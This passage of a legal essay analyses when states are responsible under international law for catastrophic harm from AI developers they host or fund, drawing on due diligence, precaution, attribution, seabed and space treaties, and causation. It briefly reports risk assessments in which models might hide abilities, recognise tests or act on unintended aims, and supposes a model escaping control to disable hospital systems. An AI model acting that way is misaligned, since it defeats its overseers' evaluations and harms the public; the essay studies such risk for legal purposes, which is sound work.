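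Multiplying probability by harm cannot be the whole test, however. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of about eight deaths, and people can imagine such a chance for almost any new technology. The Commission wanted to avoid a duty that applied to "virtually any activity", so it judged risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough by multiplication alone, but someone still has to show that the chance is real. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI researchers have no comparable records for catastrophes.

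A government also has to keep checking for risks. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and added that new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness that was there all along. An AI model may pass its safety tests in March and be found in June to have a capability its developers had not tested for. From then on, running it is an activity that involves risk, and the state's duty applies even if approving the model in March was reasonable.

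### Acting before the science is settled

Under the *precautionary principle*, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in guarding against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted the best-known version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a UN conference in 1992. It covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and under it states may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures.

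Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states. Besson notes that some prefer to call it an "approach", since neither its binding force nor its general legal source is established. In a 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea avoided this problem by treating precaution as part of due diligence, so that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2025 the International Court of Justice agreed. A month later the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) took the same position for risks of serious or irreversible harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere. The Institute is a private association of lawyers and cannot make law. Brunnée, who welcomed the Court's opinion, was one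 of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

If precaution is part of due diligence, a government that ignores a plausible warning has been careless, and it matters less whether precaution also has separate legal status. However, all these authorities were discussing the environment, and they did not define "plausible". The word must mean less than proven, or the test would add nothing, but more than impossible to refute. A reasonable reading is that there should be a credible account of how the harm would happen, with evidence for at least some of the steps.

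Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein argued that every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. On this view, people who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually noticed only one of the risks. If a regulator withholds a new drug until it is certain the drug is safe, some patients die without it. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. Similarly, a government that delayed frontier AI to avoid a catastrophe might also delay treatments that AI would have helped to discover.

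This is a strong argument against a rule that bans anything that might be harmful, but it has little force against the Rio version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone affordable measures. Sunstein accepted such weak versions and also proposed a special principle for catastrophes, under which governments should pay particular attention to the worst outcomes when they cannot estimate probabilities. The International Court of Justice also recognised the underlying problem, noting that measures against climate change can themselves create a risk of cross-border harm and that states should be cautious with technologies that bring further dangers.

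In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered another reply. He limited strong precaution to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, where some options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and where people care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. These limits prevent the paralysis by identifying which danger to avoid. Frontier AI may meet the first two conditions, but its supporters would deny that it meets the third, since they expect it to bring cures for major diseases and much new wealth.

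Irreversibility helps to settle some of these cases. If a government delays a model for three months of testing, nearly all of its benefits still arrive three months later, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Delay also does some irreversible harm, because patients the model might have saved die in those months. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for testing before release than for halting development for a decade. Due diligence leads to a similar conclusion, because it does not require states to take on disproportionate burdens.

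### What governments know now

A country bringing a claim over AI could start with what governments have signed to show what they knew, whereas the judges in the Corfu Channel case had to rely on indirect evidence. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration created no binding duties, but it is evidence of what these governments believed. In July 2025 a new US administration, much less interested in AI regulation, acknowledged in its AI Action Plan that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including in the development of biological and nuclear weapons.

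China's ruling party went further in November 2026, when an essay in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay is not a government declaration, but after its publication Chinese officials could hardly claim to be unaware of the idea.

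More specific evidence comes from the developers. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on unintended aims and contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company called the risk from such *misalignment* low. This may not be a real increase, since the assessments covered different models and used different methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also listed ways the company could be wrong: its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it realises.

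METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing.

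For a government, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because it cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as developers make models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, contains a similar warning about AI that does AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

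The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The company may have had good reason, since publishing such details could speed up the race. But a host state can pass a law that requires companies to show the evidence to officials in confidence.

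The duty has the most practical effect on how states gather information about risk. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* highlights the Court's statement that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A government with frontier AI developers on its territory therefore cannot wait for researchers to settle the question for it. Asking those developers for access would not be an excessive burden. Although METR has none of a government's legal powers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

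### When experts disagree

Many serious researchers think an AI catastrophe is implausible. Two of the most influential, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions take decades to adopt powerful tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that people can keep control through familiar methods such as auditing and limiting what a system may access. The rapid progress of AI since then does not refute their argument, which concerns adoption and control more than capability.

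Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This directly challenges the 0.1 percent example. Forecasts tend to be higher than that. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38 percent. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these figures reflect how people feel about AI and are of little use to a court.

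The objection that the size of the danger is uncertain would defeat a claim that depended on a particular number. It does less damage to a claim based on plausible indications of danger, because that test is meant for risks that nobody can yet measure. To show that a state has no duty at all, a sceptic would have to show that a properly informed observer could dismiss the danger, and uncertainty about its size is not enough for that.

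Disagreement about the risk lowers the standard of care. The International Court of Justice reserved its strictest language for harm that generally recognised evidence shows to be highly probable, and no such evidence exists for an AI catastrophe. It would therefore be hard to argue that due diligence already requires a state to shut down its AI developers. A government that investigated seriously, heard both sides and agreed with the sceptics would have a respectable defence, even if it turned out to be wrong.

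A government that cited the disagreement as its reason for not investigating would have no such defence. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor favour more research into AI's risks and closer monitoring of its failures, so a state that neglected these could not claim to be following their advice.

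## When paying for AI makes a state answerable for it

A government that supports an AI developer could break international law in three ways. The developer's conduct may count as the government's own, the government may fail to regulate a developer on its territory, or the decision to pay may itself breach a duty to other countries. A claimant has to prove something different in each case. The second case can arise even if the government has never paid the developer.

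The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission finished in 2001. The International Court of Justice relies on the Articles and regards many of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

### When a company's acts count as the state's

*Attribution* is the legal step by which someone's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. The conduct of a ministry, an army or a provincial government always counts, but a private company's normally doesn't, even if the company is headquartered in the state and sells to its army. Articles 5 and 8 contain the exceptions that matter most for AI.

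Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", such as a firm whose guards run a prison or an airline that carries out immigration checks. The state answers for such a company only when the company is using its public power. If a railway company has its own police force, the state answers for an unlawful arrest by that force but not for the sale of a train ticket. If a government authorised an AI company to decide visa applications, the company's decisions would count as the government's. Training a model or selling one to the army is ordinary commercial work, because neither gives the company legal power over anyone. Article 5 therefore does not cover most of the conduct that could lead to a catastrophe.

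Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it has to relate to the particular conduct that broke the law, so general influence over the company does not qualify.

The leading case concerns American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States paid, armed and trained them in the early 1980s. Nicaragua sued, arguing that the United States controlled the contras so thoroughly that their killings and kidnappings were American acts. The International Court of Justice (1986) accepted that the subsidies were heavy and that the contras depended on them, but rejected the argument because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

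The Court applied this test strictly. The CIA had supplied one contra force with a manual on psychological warfare, which advised fighters to stage a semblance of a trial in front of the local population and then "neutralize" judges and officials. It also recommended hiring professional criminals for unspecified "jobs". The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but it did not treat any killings that followed as American acts. The United States was responsible for its own officials' acts of producing and distributing the manual.

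American money, weapons and a manual did not make the contras' conduct American, so a Pentagon contract cannot make OpenAI's training runs acts of the United States. The contras relied heavily on American support, whereas OpenAI's 2025 award is worth at most 0.4 percent of the company's annualised revenue. That would change if officials directed a particular act. If the Pentagon instructed a developer to use its AI agents against a foreign power grid, the attack would be an American act whatever the contract was worth. If the agents then spread to hospitals in a third country, a court would probably ask whether the spread was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

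Some judges have considered the Nicaragua test too demanding. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Duško Tadić that "overall control" of an armed group was enough. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to apply that test to state responsibility. Even the looser test would not help a claimant who can show only funding, because it required more than "the mere financing and equipping" of the group. The state also had to take part in planning and supervising the group's operations.

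International law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when the owner is a state, so owning shares does not by itself make a state answerable for what the company does. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal to settle claims between them. The tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. It did attribute a company's conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. A five percent stake would therefore not make the US government answerable for everything OpenAI does. But if officials used the stake to press the company to release a model before its safety tests were finished, the release could count as an act of the state.

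Attribution is harder when an AI system does something that no person chose. Some scholars, including Jaemin Lee, have suggested that a state could make an AI system one of its organs, like a ministry. Rohit Gupta rejects this in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), because the Commission had human beings in mind when it wrote of "organs" and "entities". Gupta would instead attribute to the state the decision of the official who deployed the system. That works for a drone that follows a commander's plan, but less well for a fully autonomous system that exceeds its task. For such systems, Gupta relies on the state's duty to prevent harm. When the developer is a private company, most claims would start with that duty anyway.

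### Failing to regulate

In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. Iran had still broken the law, because its authorities did nothing to protect the embassy. When Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and declared that it would continue, the occupation became an act of the state. Likewise, if a government discovered that a company's AI agents were breaking into foreign networks and ignored it, the government would be responsible for its own inaction. If it publicly endorsed the break-ins and told the company to continue, it could become responsible for the break-ins as well.

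The 2025 climate opinion separates a company's conduct from the state's in the same way. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for the emissions of private companies. The International Court of Justice answered that, where a state has failed to regulate, the question of attributing the companies' conduct to it "does not arise", because the breach is the state's own failure to take care. By analogy, a country harmed by an AI model would have to show that officials could have regulated the developer and did not take reasonable care to do so. It would not have to show that the developer worked for the government or that training the model was unlawful. A state might plead that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, but a Verfassungsblog article predicts that it would at least have to show it had some regulation in place.

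A state can face this claim without funding the developer, but funding can make the claim easier to prove. Switzerland had to answer for its poor regulation of the industry after the Sandoz warehouse fire, whether or not it was a customer of the company. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts provide for the companies and the department to share information, so the department could hardly deny knowing of a danger that a company had reported to it. A contract also gives the government another way to protect against harm, because it can withhold payment until a developer completes certain tests. The standard of care rises with a state's knowledge and capacity, and a government that pays a developer often has more of both.

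### When the payment is itself the breach

If the complaint is about the payment itself, it is usually simple to attribute the payment to the state, because a ministry or another state body made it. The claimant's difficulty is finding a duty that the state breached by paying.

In the Nicaragua case, the United States had a duty not to intervene in Nicaragua's affairs. The International Court of Justice refused to attribute the contras' conduct to the United States, but it held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached this duty by arming, training and financing them. The court regarded even the supply of money as intervention. The United States was therefore responsible for paying the contras, though not for everything they did. But the rule against intervention forbids coercing another state, and a government that buys AI software for its tax office is not doing that.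 A country that objected to AI funding would probably have to rely on the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

The International Court of Justice made that argument easier when it considered how states might breach their duty to protect the climate. It held that a state's failure to take appropriate action against emissions "may constitute an internationally wrongful act", and its examples of such failure included producing and consuming fossil fuels, granting exploration licences and providing "fossil fuel subsidies". A subsidy can count even though it emits no carbon dioxide itself. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) explains that the judges were concerned with everything states do or fail to do that leads to emissions harming the climate, not only conduct that directly produces emissions.

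By using the word "may", the Court left open whether any particular subsidy is unlawful. The breach is the failure to take appropriate action, and a subsidy can be part of that failure. A government that subsidised heating oil for poor households while quickly cutting the country's emissions could argue that its action as a whole was appropriate.

Some public support for AI closely resembles a fossil fuel subsidy. If a state offers cheap computing for training frontier models, developers will probably train more of them, just as drivers use more petrol when the state pays part of the price. If it also refuses to regulate the developers, the state is adding to the danger as well as failing to control it.

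The comparison is weaker for the Pentagon's contracts. Each extra barrel of oil burned adds a measurable amount of carbon dioxide to the air, but one more AI contract may not change the chance of a catastrophe at all. Some contracts may even reduce it by paying for safety tests or defences against engineered diseases. A government could also object that it is buying a product at a fair price, not subsidising anyone, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because the Court's list included fossil fuel consumption, and a government that buys coal for its own power stations also pays a fair price.

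Judges would also lack a benchmark, because states have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable. In climate cases, a court can ask whether a country's policies are consistent with the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. A claim over AI would therefore have the best chance against a state that paid for a large expansion of frontier AI, attached no safety conditions and declined to regulate the recipients, and little chance against a state that bought licences for an existing chatbot.

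A state must stop whatever it is doing wrong, so what it has to change depends on whether the breach is the payment or the lack of regulation. The Court noted that a state may have to revoke the administrative and legislative measures that make up its wrongful act. If the breach is the lack of regulation, the government can keep paying the developer as long as it starts regulating it. If the breach is the payment, the government must end the payment or change its terms.

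The Articles' rule on assistance, Article 16, does not cover this situation. It makes a state responsible for aiding *another state* in committing an internationally wrongful act if the aiding state knows the circumstances, intends to help, and would itself be acting wrongfully if it committed the same act. Money can count as aid, but a company is not a state, and its conduct is not an internationally wrongful act unless some state is answerable for it. When MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, invests in OpenAI, it assists a company rather than the US government, even if that government is failing to supervise OpenAI.

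Article 16 could apply if one government paid for another government's AI project. But a state that gives money does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. A claimant would therefore have to show that the funder meant to help break the law, not just that it was careless about safety.

### Treaties that reach a project's backers

States can agree to stricter rules, and they have done so for mining the deep seabed and for launching objects into space.

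The minerals on the deep seabed lie outside every country's territory. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore or mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with a population of about 10,000, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could never pay for a serious accident. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which manages the minerals, asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to explain a sponsoring state's obligations and liability.

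Under ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a state that sponsors a company has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. This is a duty of due diligence. If the state has adopted laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance, it is not liable for the damage when the company breaks the rules anyway. The judges thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a company, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

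Sponsors must supervise mining more strictly than exploration, because mining is riskier. They also have direct duties that do not depend on how the company behaves, such as carrying out environmental impact assessments and making sure that victims of pollution can claim compensation.

A state that backed an AI developer on these terms would need a law on AI safety, officials to enforce it and a risk assessment of its own. It would have to examine a large training run more closely than a small experiment. But a state can sponsor a mining company without funding it, and the two must be linked by nationality or effective control. The regime works because the treaty forbids mining without a sponsor, and no treaty requires a company to have a sponsor before it trains a model. The seabed opinion is therefore a good guide to what a host state should do, but it is of little help for a state whose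 only connection with a foreign developer is an investment.

Space law comes closer to making the state that pays responsible. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, so a claimant does not have to prove that the government controlled the company. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 goes further by making a "launching State" "absolutely liable", regardless of fault, for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches the object, provides the territory or facility, or "procures" the launch. A government that ordered a launch from a foreign company would therefore be liable for a crash even if it had taken every precaution and had no authority over the launch site. The Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's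 own nationals, so it mainly protects people abroad.

The best-known claim under the Convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on January 24, 1978 and scattered debris, almost all of it radioactive, across a huge, thinly populated area. Nobody was hurt. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the pieces, which cost Canada nearly C$14 million. In January 1979 Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. It argued that debris which made land unfit for use was "damage to property" under the Convention, and also relied on general principles of international law. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim, without admitting liability.

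Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been difficult with a secret military satellite. A country harmed by a foreign AI model would face a similar problem, because the developer and its government would hold most of the evidence. But Cosmos 954 does not settle how far liability for funding extends, because the Soviet Union launched the satellite itself and nobody had to decide what it means to "procure" a launch. The Convention does not define that term.

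Procuring a launch most naturally means ordering it. An AI treaty with the same wording would apply to a government that commissioned a particular model. It probably wouldn't apply to one that bought shares in a developer, because investing in a company is different from ordering what it makes, just as investing in a rocket company is different from ordering each of its flights. Governments that wanted the treaty to cover investments by sovereign wealth funds would have to choose a broader word than "procures".

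### American money and the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 a US judge had to consider what a government owes when it helps pay for a foreign project that someone believes could destroy the Earth. Two private individuals, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, had sued in Hawaii that March to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva built by CERN, a European research organisation. They alleged that its collisions might produce a small black hole that would swallow the planet, a "strangelet" that would turn it into a single lump of strange matter, or a magnetic monopole that would set off another runaway reaction. CERN's own safety review had found no basis for these concerns.

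Sancho and Wagner argued that the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation should have assessed the danger before helping to pay for the machine. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii examined how much of the cost the United States had paid and how much control it had.

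The agencies had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent. In earlier cases, courts had found shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 percent too small. Gillmor did not count the millions that the agencies had budgeted for running the collider, because they had not yet spent the money. On control, the United States had helped to build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets and two of the four detectors, but it was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council and had no say in how CERN ran the machine. Gillmor concluded that US involvement in the collider was not a major federal action and dismissed the case. Gillmor also rejected the plaintiffs' reliance on a European document about the precautionary principle, because the document was not part of US law.

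Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) found the decision consistent with precedent, but noted that it was unclear when federal participation in a mixed project triggers the statute. Congress has since partly answered that question by amending the statute to exclude projects with minimal federal funding, as well as loans where the agency lacks sufficient control over how the borrower uses the money.

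Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal, ruling that Wagner had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. They considered the fear of destruction too speculative to count as an injury. They added that the United States did not control CERN, so its failure to write an impact statement would not be the cause if the Earth were destroyed, and a ruling against it would not stop the collider. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had similarly argued, in a brief for a group of physicists including two Nobel laureates, that CERN would carry on even if the United States withdrew its share. The appeal ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent.

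The case concerned a domestic paperwork rule and an alleged danger that physicists had examined and dismissed. Catastrophic risk from AI has not been dismissed in that way. Still, a court deciding whether a funding state answers for an AI project might well look at the same two things. The state's share of the cost would depend on what the judges counted as the project. If it were OpenAI as a whole, the Pentagon's 0.4 percent would be far below the 9 percent that the court in Hawaii found too little. If it were a single prototype for the armed forces, the Pentagon might be paying for all of it and setting the specifications.

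Both tests have faults when the possible harm is this large. A government's share of the cost shows how involved it is, but not how much danger it helps to create. A government that pays for nine percent of a project with a real chance of killing everyone adds more to the world's risk than one that pays for all of a badly designed bridge. The test of control discourages governments from seeking a say in safety, because a funder that asks for a vote on it becomes easier to hold responsible than one that asks for nothing. The no-harm principle creates much the same incentive for a foreign funder, since it also depends on jurisdiction or control.

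### Four governments, one accident

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down hospital systems in several countries, months after a government's officials ignored a credible warning. The government is answerable for different things depending on its connection with the developer.

When a state already hosts an AI developer, funding it mostly strengthens a claim that would exist anyway. The United States, for example, both hosts and funds developers such as OpenAI. It would be responsible for ignoring the warning because the developer was under its jurisdiction, whether or not it had paid the company. The contract would not make the escape an act of the United States unless officials had directed the conduct that led to it. But it might show that officials knew more than they admitted, and that they could have demanded tests and didn't. The government would also find it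 harder to argue that supervising the developer was too great a burden, since it already had staff managing the contract. If the money had paid for a dangerous expansion with no safety conditions, a claimant could add that the funding was part of the breach.

Britain is close to being a pure host of Google DeepMind, whose money comes from its American parent. It would owe the injured countries the same basic duty as the United States would. Having no contract through which to learn about the model would not excuse Britain, because Parliament can require the company to hand over its test results. Britain's position would be more difficult if DeepMind's staff in London had trained the model on computers in another country. Britain would have jurisdiction over the staff and the other country over the computers, and each might have failed to take care. How they would share the damages is a separate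 matter.

The United Arab Emirates has funded OpenAI through MGX without hosting its laboratory. Since MGX is a company, an injured country would first have to show that the investment was an act of the state, for instance because the government of Abu Dhabi had ordered it. Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates, but the acts of a regional government count as those of the whole state. The injured country would then have to identify a duty that the UAE had breached by investing, which would be harder. The no-harm principle hardly applies to a minority investor abroad, Article 16 does not apply, and the Court's remarks on subsidies do not clearly extend to foreign investments. UN principles on business and human rights, which include guidance on state purchasing, are not binding.

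A claimant could reply that a government always controls its own money, so the duty to prevent harm should cover the decision to invest. This is a reasonable extension of the climate opinion, and it would be most persuasive if the fund had seen the warning and then invested more, or had held a veto over safety decisions and not used it. But no court has accepted the argument, and under current law the Emirates would probably owe nothing. The law is least developed for foreign funders, whose responsibility depends most on funding because they have no other link to the developer.

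Finally, a government might build the model itself. Abu Dhabi has done this on a smaller scale through the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that has published a series of language models called Falcon. If a laboratory is part of the state, everything its staff do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The government could not say that a private company had kept the warning from it. It might still have a defence, because attributing conduct to a state does not prove that the state breached an obligation. No treaty makes states liable for AI without fault, and the state might have met its duty of care if its scientists had taken every reasonable precaution, though in this example they plainly had not.

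Many real projects would fall between a purchase and a state laboratory. A company might train a model to a government's specifications, on government computers, with officials approving each stage. The more the officials decide, the easier it is to show that the company acted under the state's direction. A government that took over a private laboratory to make it safer would probably reduce the danger to other countries if it did the job well, but it would also become answerable for the laboratory's mistakes, which had previously been the company's responsibility.

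## Causation, claims and compensation between states

To get compensation, an injured country must show that another government was careless and that the carelessness caused its losses, and it must find a court with jurisdiction over that government. The date of the breach can also be a problem, because a state might breach a duty to prevent a disaster only when the disaster happens.

### When the breach happens

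Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that must prevent a particular event breaches its obligation "when the event occurs", and the breach lasts as long as the event does. In its commentary on the Articles, *State responsibility* (2001), the International Law Commission gave the example of the Trail smelter, where Canada's breach continued for as long as the smelter polluted the air across the border.

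Preparing a wrongful act does not usually count as committing it. The commentary cites a dispute over the Danube, in which Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that the breach came only when Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube, because until then it could have abandoned the project. By the same reasoning, a government that lets a company train a dangerous model may not be in breach while it can still stop the release.

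A rule that allows claims only after harm occurs is sensible for ordinary harm, since a state that is careless but causes no harm has injured nobody. The rule is almost useless against extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a claim. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe could bring a claim, but not early enough to help prevent it.

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs, but the duty begins earlier. In its judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice (2007) explained that a state must act from the moment it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.

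A state can breach some duties before any harm occurs. If it must assess a risk, notify its neighbours or consult them, it is in breach as soon as it fails to do so. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice counted failure to carry out an environmental impact assessment and failure to regulate emissions as possible wrongful acts. It also held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not".

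That is hard to reconcile with the 2007 judgment, in which the same court held that a state cannot breach the duty to prevent genocide unless genocide takes place. The judges said in 2007 that they were interpreting one treaty, not every duty of prevention. Perhaps the duty to prevent genocide depends on an event, while the duty to protect the environment is a duty to take care, which a state can breach at any time. But the climate had already suffered serious damage by 2025, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when a state is careless and no harm has yet followed. A country worried about an untested AI model would be wise to complain first about the missing risk assessment, and only then about the general duty of prevention.

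Courts can also issue provisional measures, binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. In April 1993 the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide in Bosnia, but the massacre at Srebrenica took place two years later.

### Whether proper care would have worked

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Yugoslavia, the state that later became Serbia, had close political, military and financial links with those forces. The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been an accomplice to it. The leadership in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger, and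 Serbia could not show that it had done anything to stop the killing.

The Court did not believe Serbia's claim that it had been powerless, and held that a state cannot escape the duty even by proving that its best efforts would have failed. One reason was that several states might succeed together even if each would fail alone. Excusing each state because it would have failed alone would leave none of them responsible.

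The same question, however, decided whether Serbia owed compensation. Serbia would have to pay only if the Court could conclude, "with a sufficient degree of certainty", that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had met its duty. The Court could not conclude that, so it formally declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded no compensation. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* notes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money, but the Court's reasoning would have ruled it out anyway.

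A government that ignored a warning about an AI model would be in much the same position. An injured country could prove the breach without showing that an inspection would have found the fault. But to get compensation, it would have to show that an inspection would have found the fault and that the government would then have prevented the disaster. The government could reply that the company would have hidden the problem, or that another company would have released a similar model a few weeks later.

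The 2007 test is also all or nothing. If proper supervision would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, the victims would probably receive nothing, because the catastrophe would more likely than not have happened anyway. This favours careless governments most in fields such as AI safety, where nobody is sure which precautions work. Some national courts deal with a similar problem in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Under that approach, which the Court did not take in 2007, the government would pay 40 percent of the loss.

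The judgment is more helpful to claimants on the question of who owes a duty. Srebrenica was outside Serbia's territory, and the Court based Serbia's duty on its capacity to influence the killers, which depended partly on its distance from them and its links of every kind with them. If the no-harm principle worked the same way, a state that invested in a foreign AI developer would owe more care as its investment gave it more influence. The duty would then apply to foreign funders such as the United Arab Emirates, which existing rules hardly cover. But the Court limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so a claimant could offer it only as an analogy.

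### Many states, one catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could involve a developer in one country, an investor in another, data centres in a third and a criminal in a fourth. In the climate proceedings, which also concerned harm with many contributors, the International Court of Justice held that a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a state's wrongful act and the damage, but that a state does not escape paying just because there were other causes. The Court rejected both some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation with so many contributors and other governments' request that it presume causation.

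The Court divided causation of climate damage into two questions. Scientists can often answer the first, which is whether climate change caused or worsened a heatwave or flood. The claimant must then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which depends on the facts of the case.

Proving that AI caused the harm would be much harder in some cases than in others. If a company's AI agents shut down a power grid, investigators might be able to identify the model from computer logs. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, nothing in the virus would show which chatbot was used, or whether the terrorist could have designed it without one.

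Dividing the blame for an AI disaster would be harder than dividing it for climate change. Researchers can add up each country's emissions, and the Court relied on this when it rejected the argument that climate change had too many contributors to assign responsibility. Nobody can add up contributions to an AI accident this way. A country's share of the world's computing power, for example, indicates how much AI it builds but not how much it contributed to a particular disaster.

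An injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful act contributed to its damage, without suing the others, and a court can make each wrongdoer responsible for part of the injury. If the extent of the damage is uncertain, the International Court of Justice may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum that it considers fair on the evidence. It did this in 2022, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sought more than $11 billion from Uganda for harm done during a war and occupation, and the Court awarded $325 million.

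A government might also argue that a criminal's decision to misuse a model broke the causal chain between the government's carelessness and the harm. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, considers a version of this argument in an article on states that use AI in cyber operations. Marques argues that such a state is responsible for consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, including the results of well-known ways of manipulating AI systems, and that only a very sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the chain. Marques's examples include Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial equipment but spread well beyond it.

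Marques deals with states' own operations, but foreseeability would matter just as much in a claim over poor supervision. Governments have publicly acknowledged that AI might help people develop biological weapons, so a host state could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

### Who can bring a claim, and where

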